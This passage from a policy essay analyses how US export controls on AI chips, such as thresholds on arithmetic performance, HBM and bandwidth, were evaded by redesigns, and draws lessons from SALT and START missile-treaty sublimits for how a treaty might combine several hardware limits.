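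The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) denied that the rules were as hard to understand as commenters claimed, but it simplified the calculation. It agreed that the old measure was ambiguous after a commenter pointed out that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation". BIS considered writing a practical guide to the old formula but changed the formula instead. It answered a separate complaint about lost trade by saying that focused controls can be more complex than broad ones, such as a control on a whole country, but do not restrict civilian trade.

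The revision made TPP simpler to calculate by defining it clearly, but companies also had to work out a chip's applicable die area, compare the results with four tests, and decide whether the product counted as a data-centre chip. That classification depends partly on how the company markets the chip, so technical measurements alone can't determine it.

### December 2024: memory as a component

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) next restricted sales of HBM, though only as a separate part. The test is again a density, the memory's bandwidth divided by the area of its package or stack. HBM needs a licence if the result is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, the generation in the H100, provides up to 819 gigabytes per second on roughly 110 square millimetres,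 which comes to about 7, so a supplier could not get below the threshold by selling a slightly slower version, as Nvidia had done with its chips.

Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the rules' aims as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic semiconductor industry. The second aim explains why BIS controlled a component, high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Limits on finished American chips don't stop a Chinese company from designing its own accelerator, but that company still needs HBM, and at the time it had to import most of its supply.

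The control did not cover HBM that a manufacturer had already packaged with a processor. Nvidia could therefore keep selling the H20 with 96 gigabytes of HBM, although a supplier needed a licence to sell the same memory separately. In 2023, BIS had refused a commenter's request for a comparable exemption, for computers that contain a single restricted chip, because companies could use it to get around the chip control. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that a supplier had got around the HBM control this way, packaging the memory with cheap logic dies and weak solder so that the buyer in China could remove it.

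### April 2025: memory, links and their sum

In April 2025 the government finally limited the memory bandwidth of finished chips. It did so through letters to individual companies, which BIS can use to impose a licence requirement without publishing a rule. The exact thresholds come from press and analyst reports. According to these, a chip needed a licence if it reached any one of three figures:

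- 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth
- 1,100 gigabytes per second of input-output bandwidth, meaning its links to other chips
- 1,700 gigabytes per second for the two together

This was the strictest form the US limits had taken. Reaching any one of the three limits was enough to trigger the restriction, so a designer had to stay below all of them, as under a composite cap. The H20's memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s was nearly three times the first limit. Its links, at 900 GB/s for other accelerators and 128 GB/s for the host computer, totaled 1,028 GB/s, just below the second. The third limit, on the sum of memory and link bandwidth, prevented a designer from coming close to both of the other limits at once, which would have given a total of nearly 2,500 GB/s.

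Nvidia told investors that the government had said it was concerned the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The company expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on H20 inventory and commitments. The requirement also applied to AMD's MI308, another accelerator for China.

Nvidia again designed a chip to fit the limits. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the new RTX 6000D used ordinary graphics memory instead of HBM and had a memory bandwidth of 1,398 gigabytes per second, just below the limit of 1,400. The limit on the sum of memory and link bandwidth left at most 302 gigabytes per second for links, which is enough for a normal connection to a host computer but far less than the bandwidth of the H20's links to other accelerators. Nvidia had been able to offset the 2023 limits on arithmetic by adding memory bandwidth. Those limits still applied, and now memory and link bandwidth were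 capped as well.

The new limits had little time to show their effect. In July 2025, about three months after the letters, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20, which had not changed since April. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to negotiations with China over rare-earth magnets. In August the White House confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying both the H20 and the slower RTX 6000D. Weak demand for the RTX 6000D is therefore poor evidence that the limits had made it useless.

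### January 2026: higher ceilings and a share of sales

The January 2026 rule loosened the controls. Chips below both a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second still need a licence but now qualify for case-by-case review. The Bureau of Industry and Security named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples and, judging by the figures, appears to have chosen the limits to fit them.

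| Chip | TPP | Share of TPP limit | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Share of bandwidth limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 75% | 4,800 | 74% |
| MI325X | 20,919 | 99.6% | 6,000 | 92% |

Nvidia designed chips in 2022 and 2023 to comply with the export limits, but BIS appears to have set the 2026 limits so that chips already on sale would fall within them.

BIS caps only these two of the five quantities that exporters declare. Memory capacity is uncapped, and the two example chips differ widely in it, with 256 gigabytes on the MI325X and 141 on the H200. BIS can still consider memory capacity, interconnect and power when it decides on an application, but an exporter can't know in advance how much interconnect or memory BIS would find too much. The declared figures also limit what can be shipped to some extent, because an independent laboratory must confirm the chip's specifications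 before export.

The rule's notes require companies to count DRAM traffic as either memory or interconnect bandwidth, so they can't hide it by changing how they connect the memory. The notes cover both HBM and DRAM outside the package, such as the memory on a graphics card. When a chip reaches DRAM in another machine over its interconnect, the company may leave that traffic out of the memory figure only if it includes it in the interconnect figure.

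Suppose a chip reads its own HBM at 5,000 gigabytes per second and a separate pool of DRAM at 2,000 over its interconnect. If the company counts the pool as memory, the total is 7,000 and the chip is over the limit, but if it counts the pool as interconnect, the memory figure stays at 5,000 and the chip qualifies. The notes require the company to declare the extra 2,000, but it can choose to do so under interconnect, which has no ceiling. Under the April 2025 letters, moving traffic between the two categories would not have changed their sum. The notes would therefore constrain companies much more in an agreement that also capped interconnect, or capped the two together.

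The applicant must also show that the combined TPP of chips exported to China and Macau will be no more than half that of chips shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The comparison covers only the chips named in the application, starting from the date they first went on sale in the United States. If American customers had received a million H200s since then, with a total TPP of 15.8 billion, exporters could send China and Macau up to 7.9 billion, or 500,000 H200s.

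The limit refers only to TPP, but it also restricts memory, bandwidth and power. Every H200 has these in the same proportion to its TPP, so half the H200s' combined TPP comes with half of each. This is the only limit in the sequence that applies to the number of chips as well as their design. It does not cap China's fleet, because it excludes other models and the chips China makes itself, and because the permitted number grows whenever American customers buy more.

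The 50% rule also makes it almost pointless to design a chip specially for China. A chip like the H20, which Nvidia did not sell in the United States, would have no American shipments, so its limit for China would be zero. According to BIS's summary, an eligible chip must also have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. The applicant must explain any change to a model's specifications. These conditions block redesign around the thresholds without adding a third or fourth technical ceiling. However, they depend on the seller having a large home market, and a treaty could not apply them to a country that builds chips only for itself.

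Officials gave mostly commercial reasons for the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) links it to President Trump's announcement of 8 December 2025 that the H200 could be sold to approved Chinese customers. Trump spoke of jobs, manufacturing and benefits to taxpayers. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, said that controls should change with technology and that the sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

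Money also seems to have shaped the rule. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the government raised tariffs on chips at the same performance thresholds at the same time. The new review policy applies only to chips exported from the United States, where the independent testing must also take place. Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to enter the United States on their way to China, so the government could charge a tariff on them.

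BIS does not appear to have changed the two limits during the rest of 2026. In November it issued a rule that covers remote access to chips in foreign data centres and rescinds the unenforced diffusion rule of January 2025. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists no revision of the January thresholds among the changes. On the day the government announced the rule, Trump defended sales of less advanced chips as "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

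### Engineering and bargaining

The chips that China could buy changed with the limits. These are their main quantities compared with the H100:

| Chip | Relevant limits | Arithmetic | Memory bandwidth | Links to other accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | October 2022 | 100% | 100% | 44% |
| H20 | October 2023 | 15% | 119% | 100% |
| H200 | January 2026 | 100% | 143% | 100% |

The first two rows are good evidence that a supplier will cut what a rule limits and keep or raise what it doesn't. Ordinary commercial reasons can hardly explain the H20, given Dylan Patel's account of its cost and price. The RTX 6000D fits the same pattern. Its memory bandwidth is almost exactly at the limit, at about 42% of the H100's.

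The evidence that extra limits reduce useful capability is weaker. The 2023 rule cut the arithmetic performance of the best chip Nvidia could freely sell to China by 85%, but that chip was still better than the H100 for some kinds of inference. The April 2025 limits would have closed that gap. They were the closest the United States came to a composite cap on finished chips, but within about three months the government agreed to license the main chip they covered. The evidence also comes from only a handful of products, nearly all from one company.

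Engineering reasons explain the 2023 changes fairly well, because BIS identified a workaround and wrote a test to stop it. They don't explain the later reversals. The reported memory bandwidth limit in April 2025 was 1,400 gigabytes per second, and the limit in January 2026 was 6,500. The first determined whether a chip needed a licence and the second determines how BIS reviews an application, but the government still went from blocking the H20 to considering sales of the H200, which has the same links, more memory bandwidth and almost seven times the arithmetic performance. The H200 had been on the market since 2024, so no new discovery about its performance can explain the change. A treaty negotiator should not read 21,000 or 6,500 as an estimate of how much hardware is safe.

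A chip seller also responds to limits differently from a country bound by a treaty. Nvidia could redesign each chip, but it had no reason to help customers get around the limits by building bigger clusters or power plants. A government that owned or directed the use of its chips could redesign them, build bigger clusters and add power all at once, as Huawei did on a smaller scale when it joined 384 weaker chips. The export record therefore probably understates how much substitution a treaty would face. But a treaty would also bind the buyer, and could prohibit some responses that export rules allow.

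BIS took a year to close the gap that had allowed exports of the A800 and H800. The gap in memory bandwidth stayed open for 18 months, from October 2023 to April 2025. BIS could close both on its own authority and at short notice. It told commenters that even a six-month delay to the 2022 rule would have given Chinese companies time to stockpile equipment. Two governments negotiating an amendment would probably need more than six months, and each would know which hardware to stockpile in the meantime. A treaty would therefore have to cap the likely substitutes from the start, or give a joint body the power to add a ceiling quickly.

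## How missile treaties answered substitution: from SALT launcher limits to START sublimits

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem when they limited nuclear missiles. In 1972 they froze the number of missile launchers, and both then put more warheads on each missile. Later treaties added ceilings, and START I, signed in 1991, had seven. These treaties are closer to a composite cap than export rules are, because they limited what two rival governments could build for themselves.

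### Launchers, warheads and throw-weight

A **launcher** is the equipment that holds and fires a missile, such as an underground silo or a tube in a submarine. The treaties cover intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which are launched from land and can fly more than 5,500 kilometres, and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs).

A **warhead** is the nuclear explosive. It travels inside a re-entry vehicle, a shell that protects it as it falls back through the atmosphere.

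**Throw-weight** is the weight of what the rocket sends towards its targets. It includes the re-entry vehicles, the mechanism that aims and releases them, and any decoys for getting past defences. A missile with more throw-weight can carry more warheads, or heavier ones.

The first long-range missiles carried one warhead each. Time's *Busload of Megatons* describes an early improvement that dropped three warheads in an unguided cluster. The next step was the **multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV)**. The article, written before MIRVs were in service, compares the system to a bus. Above the atmosphere, a small platform with its own engine and guidance releases one re-entry vehicle towards a target, then changes course and releases another towards a different target. With MIRVs, a single launcher could threaten several targets, so the number of launchers no longer showed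 how much a country could destroy.

### The 1972 freeze

The *Interim Agreement on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1972) came out of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) and was to last five years. It barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting to build new fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, and from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for modern heavy ones. The text gives no total for silos, but the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* lists how many each side had.

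| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers at signature | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

A country could go above its starting number of submarine launchers only by retiring one older launcher for each one it added. If both countries had done this by retiring only old ICBM launchers, their launcher totals would have stayed at 1,710 and 2,358.

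The agreement did not limit most other quantities, including bombers, the number of warheads on a missile, and accuracy. Article IV expressly allowed both countries to modernise and replace their missiles. The United States wanted a ban on mobile ICBMs but withdrew the proposal to get an agreement, and stated unilaterally that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's aims.

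The only real limit on missile size was indirect, through an agreement not to increase silo dimensions by more than 10 to 15%. The parties could not agree on what made a missile "heavy", so the United States issued its own definition, which the Soviet Union had not accepted.

Warhead numbers then rose, as Norris and Cochran (1997) show in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, a data paper for the Natural Resources Defense Council. They reprint the US Defense Department's estimates for both countries alongside their own.

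| Year | United States (Defense Department) | Soviet Union (Defense Department) | Soviet Union (Norris and Cochran) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 4,000 | 1,800 | 2,327 |
| 1971 | 4,700 | 2,100 | 2,469 |
| 1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 | 2,550 |
| 1973 | 6,784 | 2,200 | 2,681 |
| 1974 | 7,650 | 2,500 | 2,843 |
| 1975 | 8,500 | 2,500 | 3,565 |
| 1976 | 8,900 | 3,500 | 4,005 |
| 1977 | 9,000 | over 4,000 | 4,518 |
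| 1978 | 9,200 | 5,000 | 5,517 |
| 1979 | 9,200 | 6,000 | 6,700 |
| 1980 | 9,000 | 7,000 | 7,488 |

Norris and Cochran count at the end of each year. The Defense Department's figures are for late in the year in 1970 and 1971, mid-year from 1972 to 1976, and 1 January of the following year from 1977 on. Its figures are also lower because it published only unclassified estimates. On either count, the Soviet total nearly tripled between 1972 and 1980. The American total rose by more than half and levelled off after 1976.

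The American silos show how this could happen under a freeze. The Air Force had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in 1967 and still had 1,000 in July 1975. By then 550 of them were Minuteman IIIs, which could carry three warheads each, so the same silos could hold 2,100 warheads.

### Did the freeze cause the growth?

The United States began putting more warheads on each missile before the agreement limited launchers, so the dates don't support the view that the limits led both countries to do this. The first Minuteman IIIs went on alert in August 1970, and the first submarine with MIRVed Poseidon missiles sailed in March 1971, more than a year before the agreement. The United States had also chosen to stop adding launchers in 1967. By the Defense Department's figures, it added about 1,100 warheads a year in the 18 months before the agreement and about 800 a year in the four years after it.

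American planners also wanted MIRVs to counter Soviet missile defence, because a defender has to intercept each warhead separately. Krepon, in *Why MIRV?*, quotes John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, telling Congress in 1969 that the United States had to hedge against the Galosh, a Soviet anti-missile system. The physicist Herbert York, in *The Origins of MIRV*, traces the weapon to several separate military requirements and argues that cancelling any one line of work would have made little difference.

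The parties also missed a chance to stop MIRVs. According to a memoir that Krepon quotes, the American proposal would have banned deployment but let the United States keep producing and stockpiling MIRVs it had already tested. The Soviet proposal would have banned production and deployment but allowed the Soviet Union to test. Neither proposal suited the other side. A ban on flight tests would have been easier to monitor, and an advisory committee told the Nixon administration that monitoring it would not require inspectors on the ground.

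The two governments signed a treaty limiting missile defences on the same day as the launcher freeze. This weakened the original case for MIRVs, but deployment continued. *MIRV* (1976), a declassified American history of the programme, discusses why the Soviet Union was putting MIRVs on three new missiles when neither the United States nor China had extensive defences. Part of the explanation it gives is that American MIRVs contributed to the arms race to the extent that Soviet leaders saw them as preparation for a first strike (quoted in the National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)*).

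*In defense of silo-based ICBMs* (2021), an essay on a site that follows Russian nuclear forces, finds that missile defence was not a factor in the Soviet decision. It argues instead that if only a handful of some 200 heavy missiles survived an American attack, Soviet commanders would want each survivor to carry ten warheads. That reasoning would apply even without a treaty, but it is stronger when a country can't build more silos.

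The freeze probably did more to encourage MIRVs in the Soviet Union than in the United States. The Soviet Union was still adding launchers during the talks, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, and the agreement stopped it from adding more on land. Soviet warhead numbers rose slowly for two years, then quickly once new missiles with MIRVs entered service in the mid-1970s. But missiles take years to develop, so Soviet engineers had presumably started on these before the agreement. Without the freeze, the Soviet Union might have built more silos and put MIRVs in them as well. The launcher limit did not cause MIRVs, but it left them as the main legal way to add warheads on land.

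### SALT II and its ceilings within ceilings

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II, 1979) set the same four ceilings for both countries, each a sublimit of the one before. The overall ceiling and the 1,320 limit came from the 1974 Vladivostok accord.

| Ceiling | What counts towards it |
|---|---|
| 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981 | ICBM and SLBM launchers, heavy bombers and long-range ballistic missiles on aircraft |
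| 1,320 | Everything in the total that carries MIRVs, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles |
| 1,200 | Ballistic missiles with MIRVs |
| 820 | Land-based missiles with MIRVs |

A country with 820 MIRVed ICBMs could have up to 380 MIRVed missiles on submarines. It could have more on submarines if it had fewer on land, but it could not exceed 820 on land by having fewer on submarines. The sublimit therefore discouraged both sides from concentrating MIRVs in silos.

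Observers can't easily see how many warheads a missile in its silo carries, so the negotiators counted launchers by type. Once a party had tested a missile type with MIRVs, every launcher of the type built for that missile counted as MIRVed, whatever was in it. The Soviet Union even agreed to count all the ICBM launchers in two areas of Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, as MIRVed.

SALT II also limited the number of warheads on each missile. For existing ICBMs, the maximum was the largest number the party had used in a flight test by May 1979.

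| Missile | Country | Most re-entry vehicles tested |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | United States | 7 |
| Poseidon (submarine) | United States | 14 |
| Trident C-4 (submarine) | United States | 7 |
| SS-17 | Soviet Union | 4 |
| SS-19 | Soviet Union | 6 |
| SS-18 (heavy) | Soviet Union | 10 |
| SS-N-18 (submarine) | Soviet Union | 7 |

The United States had deployed the Minuteman III with no more than three warheads and agreed to keep to that limit. Each country could introduce one new type of light ICBM, with at most ten warheads. SALT II also barred either country from fitting an existing MIRVed ICBM with lighter re-entry vehicles than it had already tested. Otherwise, engineers could have divided the same throw-weight among more, smaller warheads.

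SALT II closed a gap in the 1972 rule on silo size. If a party could increase both the diameter and the depth of a silo by 15%, the volume would grow by 1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15, or 52%. SALT II limited the increase in volume itself to 32%, the same as a 15% increase in diameter alone, and let the party choose which dimension to enlarge.

Neither country ratified SALT II. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* records that in January 1980 President Carter asked the Senate to postpone it. Both countries still observed its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The ceilings seem to have affected what they deployed. By Norris and Cochran's figures, the Soviet Union's three MIRVed ICBMs reached 150, 308 and 360 launchers at full deployment, for a total of 818, two below the sublimit. In 1985 the United States took the submarine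 *Sam Rayburn* out of service to stay within its own MIRV ceiling.

But SALT II had no ceiling on the total number of warheads, and the limits it did set were high. A country could have complied with 820 ICBMs carrying ten warheads each and 380 submarine missiles carrying fourteen each, a total of 13,520 warheads on missiles alone. The Soviet total, including warheads on bombers, rose from 6,700 at the end of 1979 to 9,997 at the end of 1985.

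Soviet throw-weight alarmed American analysts because it could let Soviet missiles carry many more warheads. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) recounts that some intelligence projections in the 1970s predicted as many as 14,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. The actual number was far lower, but the projections help explain why the next treaty limited warheads and throw-weight directly.

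### START I and the counted warhead

The State Department's *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, the text of START I, gave the parties seven years after it entered into force to reach its limits. Each limit blocked one way of compensating for another limit but still left some substitution possible.

| Ceiling | Substitution it prevented | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
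| 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers | Adding missiles or bombers with few warheads each | More warheads on each one |
| 6,000 counted warheads | Adding warheads to each missile | Bomber weapons beyond the counted number |
| 4,900 counted warheads on ballistic missiles | Using the bombers' share of the total for missiles | Moving warheads between land and sea |
| 1,540 on heavy ICBMs, and 154 such missiles | Concentrating warheads on the largest missiles | Lighter ICBMs with up to ten warheads |
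| 1,100 on mobile ICBMs | Concentrating warheads on missiles that are hard to find | Silos and submarines |
| 3,600 tonnes of missile throw-weight | Keeping spare lifting capacity for more or heavier warheads | Better accuracy |

Which limit a country reached first depended on the missiles it built, so neither limit alone would have restrained every force. A country that put ten warheads on each missile would reach the limit of 4,900 missile warheads with 490 missiles. If each missile carried only one warhead, the country would reach the limit of 1,600 delivery vehicles first, using less than a third of its missile warhead allowance.

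Several ceilings mattered mainly to one side. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text* gives the totals for September 1990, calculated under the treaty's counting rules:

| | Limit | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | 1,600 | 2,246 | 2,500 |
| Counted warheads | 6,000 | 10,563 | 10,271 |
| Counted warheads on ballistic missiles | 4,900 | 8,210 | 9,416 |
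| Counted warheads on heavy ICBMs | 1,540 | 0 | 3,080 |
| Throw-weight (tonnes) | 3,600 | 2,361 | 6,626 |

START I required the Soviet Union to cut its throw-weight by 46%, while the United States could have raised its own by half. The United States had no heavy missiles, and the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance* says the sublimit on mobile missiles applied in practice only to the Soviet Union, because the United States chose not to deploy any.

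The "warheads" in these totals are units of account. Existing missile types had an agreed number of warheads, and for new types the parties would normally use the largest number tested. They anticipated that a country might test a powerful new missile with only one or two warheads to get a low count. For most new designs, the count therefore had a minimum:

Minimum warheads = 40% of throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested, rounded down

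In modern designs, re-entry vehicles take up roughly half of a missile's throw-weight, but the Soviet Union insisted on a figure of 40% because some of its missiles were less efficient. At 40%, a missile with a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and 100-kilogram re-entry vehicles would count as carrying at least four warheads (0.4 × 1,100 ÷ 100 = 4.4, rounded down).

A country could also lower its warhead count by taking warheads off existing missiles, but it could put them back during a crisis. START I limited the credit for such removals to 1,250 warheads. If a country removed more than two warheads from a missile, it had to destroy the platform that held them and install a new one.

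The counting rules were much more lenient for bombers. A heavy bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. Norris and Cochran estimate that American bombers on alert carried an average of about 22 nuclear weapons for most of the Cold War. The first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads each, though they could carry up to 20 missiles. The first 180 Soviet ones counted as eight each, though they could carry up to 16. This left up to 1,500 American and 1,440 Soviet cruise missiles uncounted. Each additional bomber counted as the number of missiles it could carry.

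The discount deliberately gave both countries a reason to favour bombers over missiles, because bombers take hours to reach their targets and so are less useful for a surprise attack. Sea-launched nuclear cruise missiles also stayed outside the treaty's ceilings and were covered by separate political declarations.

Soviet, and later Russian, strategic warheads fell from 11,540 at the end of 1989 to about 7,250 at the end of 1996. START does not explain the whole decline, because the Soviet Union collapsed in those years and Russia had little money for its forces. SALT II is in some ways better evidence that sublimits affect behaviour, because both countries kept within its sublimits while they were still competing.

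### How far the analogy with AI hardware holds

The analogy works best for a limit on the number of chips. If a treaty had fixed the number of accelerators when the A100 was the best available, each country could have tripled its computing power by replacing its A100s with H100s. The Air Force did much the same when it replaced single-warhead missiles with three-warhead ones.

The equivalent of START's warhead ceiling would be a ceiling on the fleet's total TPP. This would also remove the incentive to design chips just below a threshold, which was a problem under the export rules. Nvidia gained a great deal by keeping the H20 just below a threshold, but under a fleet total, a chip with slightly less TPP would use only slightly less of the allowance.

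The missile treaties counted launchers and warheads, but they also limited silo volume and throw-weight, which vary continuously. SALT II treated an ICBM as a new type if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5% from that of existing missiles. Negotiators could set similar tolerances for continuous chip properties such as memory bandwidth or power.

AI hardware poses a harder problem because it has no unit as useful as the warhead. Even the warhead count is imperfect. *In defense of silo-based ICBMs* estimates that Soviet MIRVed missiles could have destroyed no more than about 20% of Minuteman silos in the 1970s, despite their growing numbers. But more warheads always meant more possible targets, whereas the ranking of two chips can reverse with the task, as it does for the H20 and the H100. A fleet total in TPP would count the H20 as 15% of an H100 even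 for generating text, where the H20 can be faster. This would work like the discount for bombers, except that nobody would have chosen it. Separate limits on arithmetic and memory bandwidth avoid the need to set an exchange rate between them.

START's 40% rule has a possible counterpart in die area. Negotiators might suspect that a chip with a large die and low declared performance had more capacity than its owner admitted. If they counted every chip as having at least 40% of the TPP of an H100 with the same die area, the H20 would count as about 6,300 instead of 2,368. That would be sensible if the owner could reactivate the disabled circuits, but unfair if the manufacturer had disabled them permanently. Throw-weight is harder to translate, because engineers could use a missile's spare throw-weight to add warheads years later, but nobody can turn a finished chip's spare memory bandwidth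 into arithmetic.

None of the missile ceilings limited accuracy, and one accurate warhead could destroy a target that would otherwise have needed several. The closer parallel in AI is software, because better algorithms let a developer get more from the same hardware.

The analogy with missiles is weakest on time, because AI chips are replaced much faster. The Minuteman III entered service in 1970 and was still on START's list of existing missiles in 1991. A generation of AI chips lasts a year or two, so START's seven-year reduction period would span at least three of them. SALT II could allow each country a single new type of ICBM, but a similar rule for chips would stop ordinary commercial development. A chip treaty would have to assign values to new models as they appeared, and its ceilings might need revision much sooner than a missile treaty's.

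START I referred disputes over new kinds of weapon to a joint commission, but it did not require a party to delay deployment while the commission discussed them. A new missile takes years to build in large numbers, which leaves time to settle a dispute, but a new accelerator could make up much of a country's fleet before the two sides agreed how to count it.

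## Ways of combining several limits into one rule

Negotiators limiting both arithmetic and memory bandwidth must decide how the two limits work together. They could set a ceiling on each quantity, or combine the quantities into one score and cap that. A chip that is legal under one rule can be illegal under another, and each rule gives designers a different target.

### Three chips under six rules

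Suppose a treaty's reference levels are a TPP of 10,000 and a memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second. Three imaginary chips compare with those levels as follows:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Arithmetic ratio, a | Bandwidth ratio, m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 9,000 | 3,600 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Arithmetic-heavy | 16,000 | 1,200 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Memory-heavy | 4,000 | 7,200 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

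Under the roofline model, the memory-heavy chip would generate text for a single user six times as fast as the arithmetic-heavy chip, but the arithmetic-heavy chip would be up to four times as fast in pretraining.

Each rule below turns a and m into a score and forbids any chip that scores above 1.

| Rule | Score | Balanced | Arithmetic-heavy | Memory-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ceilings | Larger of a and m | 0.90 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
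| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.5a + 0.5m | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Weighted sum, 70% arithmetic | 0.7a + 0.3m | 0.90 | 1.21 | 0.82 |
| Weighted product, equal weights | √(a × m) | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Smallest ratio | Smaller of a and m | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Separate ceilings and a limit on the sum | Largest of a, m and (a + m) ÷ 1.5 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 1.80 |

The memory-heavy chip scores highest under three of the rules, the balanced chip under two, and the arithmetic-heavy chip under one. The product and smallest-ratio rules permit all three chips, while the last rule permits none.

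Nvidia's H20 is a real example, with an arithmetic ratio of 0.15 and a bandwidth ratio of 1.19 relative to the H100. It scores 0.67 under the equal-weight sum, 0.42 under the product and 0.15 under the smallest ratio. Only the two rules with separate ceilings would forbid it.

The differences are easier to see on a graph with *a* on the horizontal axis and *m* on the vertical. Each chip is a point, and each rule permits the points inside some area. The same graph works for a fleet if *a* and *m* are the fleet's totals divided by its ceilings.

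### Separate ceilings: a rectangle

Under separate ceilings, a chip is legal if a ≤ 1 and m ≤ 1, so the permitted designs form a square with its outer corner at a = 1, m = 1. Lowering one quantity does not raise the limit on the other. A designer who wants the most capable general-purpose chip therefore builds at the corner, while one who only wants to generate text builds along the top edge, with full bandwidth and little arithmetic.

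Dividing each quantity by its limit and capping the larger ratio at 1 is equivalent to capping each quantity separately, because the larger ratio is at or below 1 exactly when both are. This form gives a single number, so a party can report that it is at 90% of its limit, and whichever ratio is larger identifies the binding limit. It doesn't let a party exceed one limit by staying further below the other.

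Separate ceilings disadvantage parties whose hardware has a different ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth than the ceilings do. The owner of arithmetic-heavy chips would reach the arithmetic ceiling after using only 19% of its bandwidth allowance, and the owner of memory-heavy chips would reach the bandwidth ceiling after using 22% of its arithmetic allowance.

### A weighted sum: a sloping line

A weighted sum caps w × a + (1 − w) × m, where w is the weight on arithmetic. The boundary is a straight line whose slope is the exchange rate between arithmetic and bandwidth. At equal weights, the line runs from a = 2, m = 0 to a = 0, m = 2, so a designer at any point along it who gives up 1,000 TPP may add 400 gigabytes per second of bandwidth.

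Small changes in the weights can change which chips the rule allows. Equal weights allow the arithmetic-heavy chip and forbid the memory-heavy one, while a 70% weight on arithmetic does the opposite. Lowering a quantity's weight also raises its maximum. At a weight of 0.3, bandwidth can reach 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, times the reference level.

### A weighted product: a curve that never meets the axes

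A weighted product caps a^w × m^(1 − w), which at equal weights is the square root of a × m. Designers trade one quantity for the other in proportional steps. At equal weights, a designer who halves arithmetic may double bandwidth, and may repeat the trade. The boundary curves towards the origin and never reaches either axis, so the rule sets no maximum for either quantity.

A designer of a chip for single-user text generation could trade away most of its arithmetic for bandwidth, because the job needs very little arithmetic. With 8% of the reference arithmetic, the formula would allow 12.5 times the reference bandwidth, or 50,000 gigabytes per second. That is about six times the bandwidth of each chip in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. Memory technology would limit the chip's bandwidth to well below what the treaty allows.

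### The smallest ratio: a measure of the bottleneck

The smaller of a and m looks like the best measure of capability, because the scarcer quantity often determines a chip's speed. A chip at the reference levels does 625 trillion 16-bit operations and reads 4 trillion bytes per second, so a job with about 156 operations per byte keeps it fully busy. For that one job, the roofline model predicts that any chip's speed relative to the reference exactly equals the smaller of a and m.

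A rule that restricts a chip only if it is above both ceilings is a very weak cap. If either quantity is below its ceiling, the other can grow without limit, so the permitted area is L-shaped and unbounded along both axes. The October 2022 export controls used this form for arithmetic and interconnect, and Nvidia avoided them with the A800.

An owner can also combine chips with opposite weaknesses. An arithmetic-heavy chip with a score of 0.3 and a memory-heavy chip with a score of 0.4 add up to 0.7, while two balanced chips add up to 1.8. Yet the mixed pair has more arithmetic and more bandwidth than the balanced pair, at 2.0 and 2.1 times the reference amounts. The owner could use the arithmetic-heavy chips to read prompts and the memory-heavy chips to generate text. LMSYS ran those two stages on separate groups of chips in its DeepSeek tests.

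### Separate ceilings with a limit on the sum

Negotiators can cut off the rectangle's outer corner by adding a third condition, such as a + m ≤ 1.5. The balanced chip, at 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, would then be illegal, and its designer would have to reduce both ratios to 0.75. The April 2025 US limits on memory and link bandwidth had this shape, according to investingLive's summary of Financial Times reporting, and their limit on the sum removed about a fifth of the rectangle.

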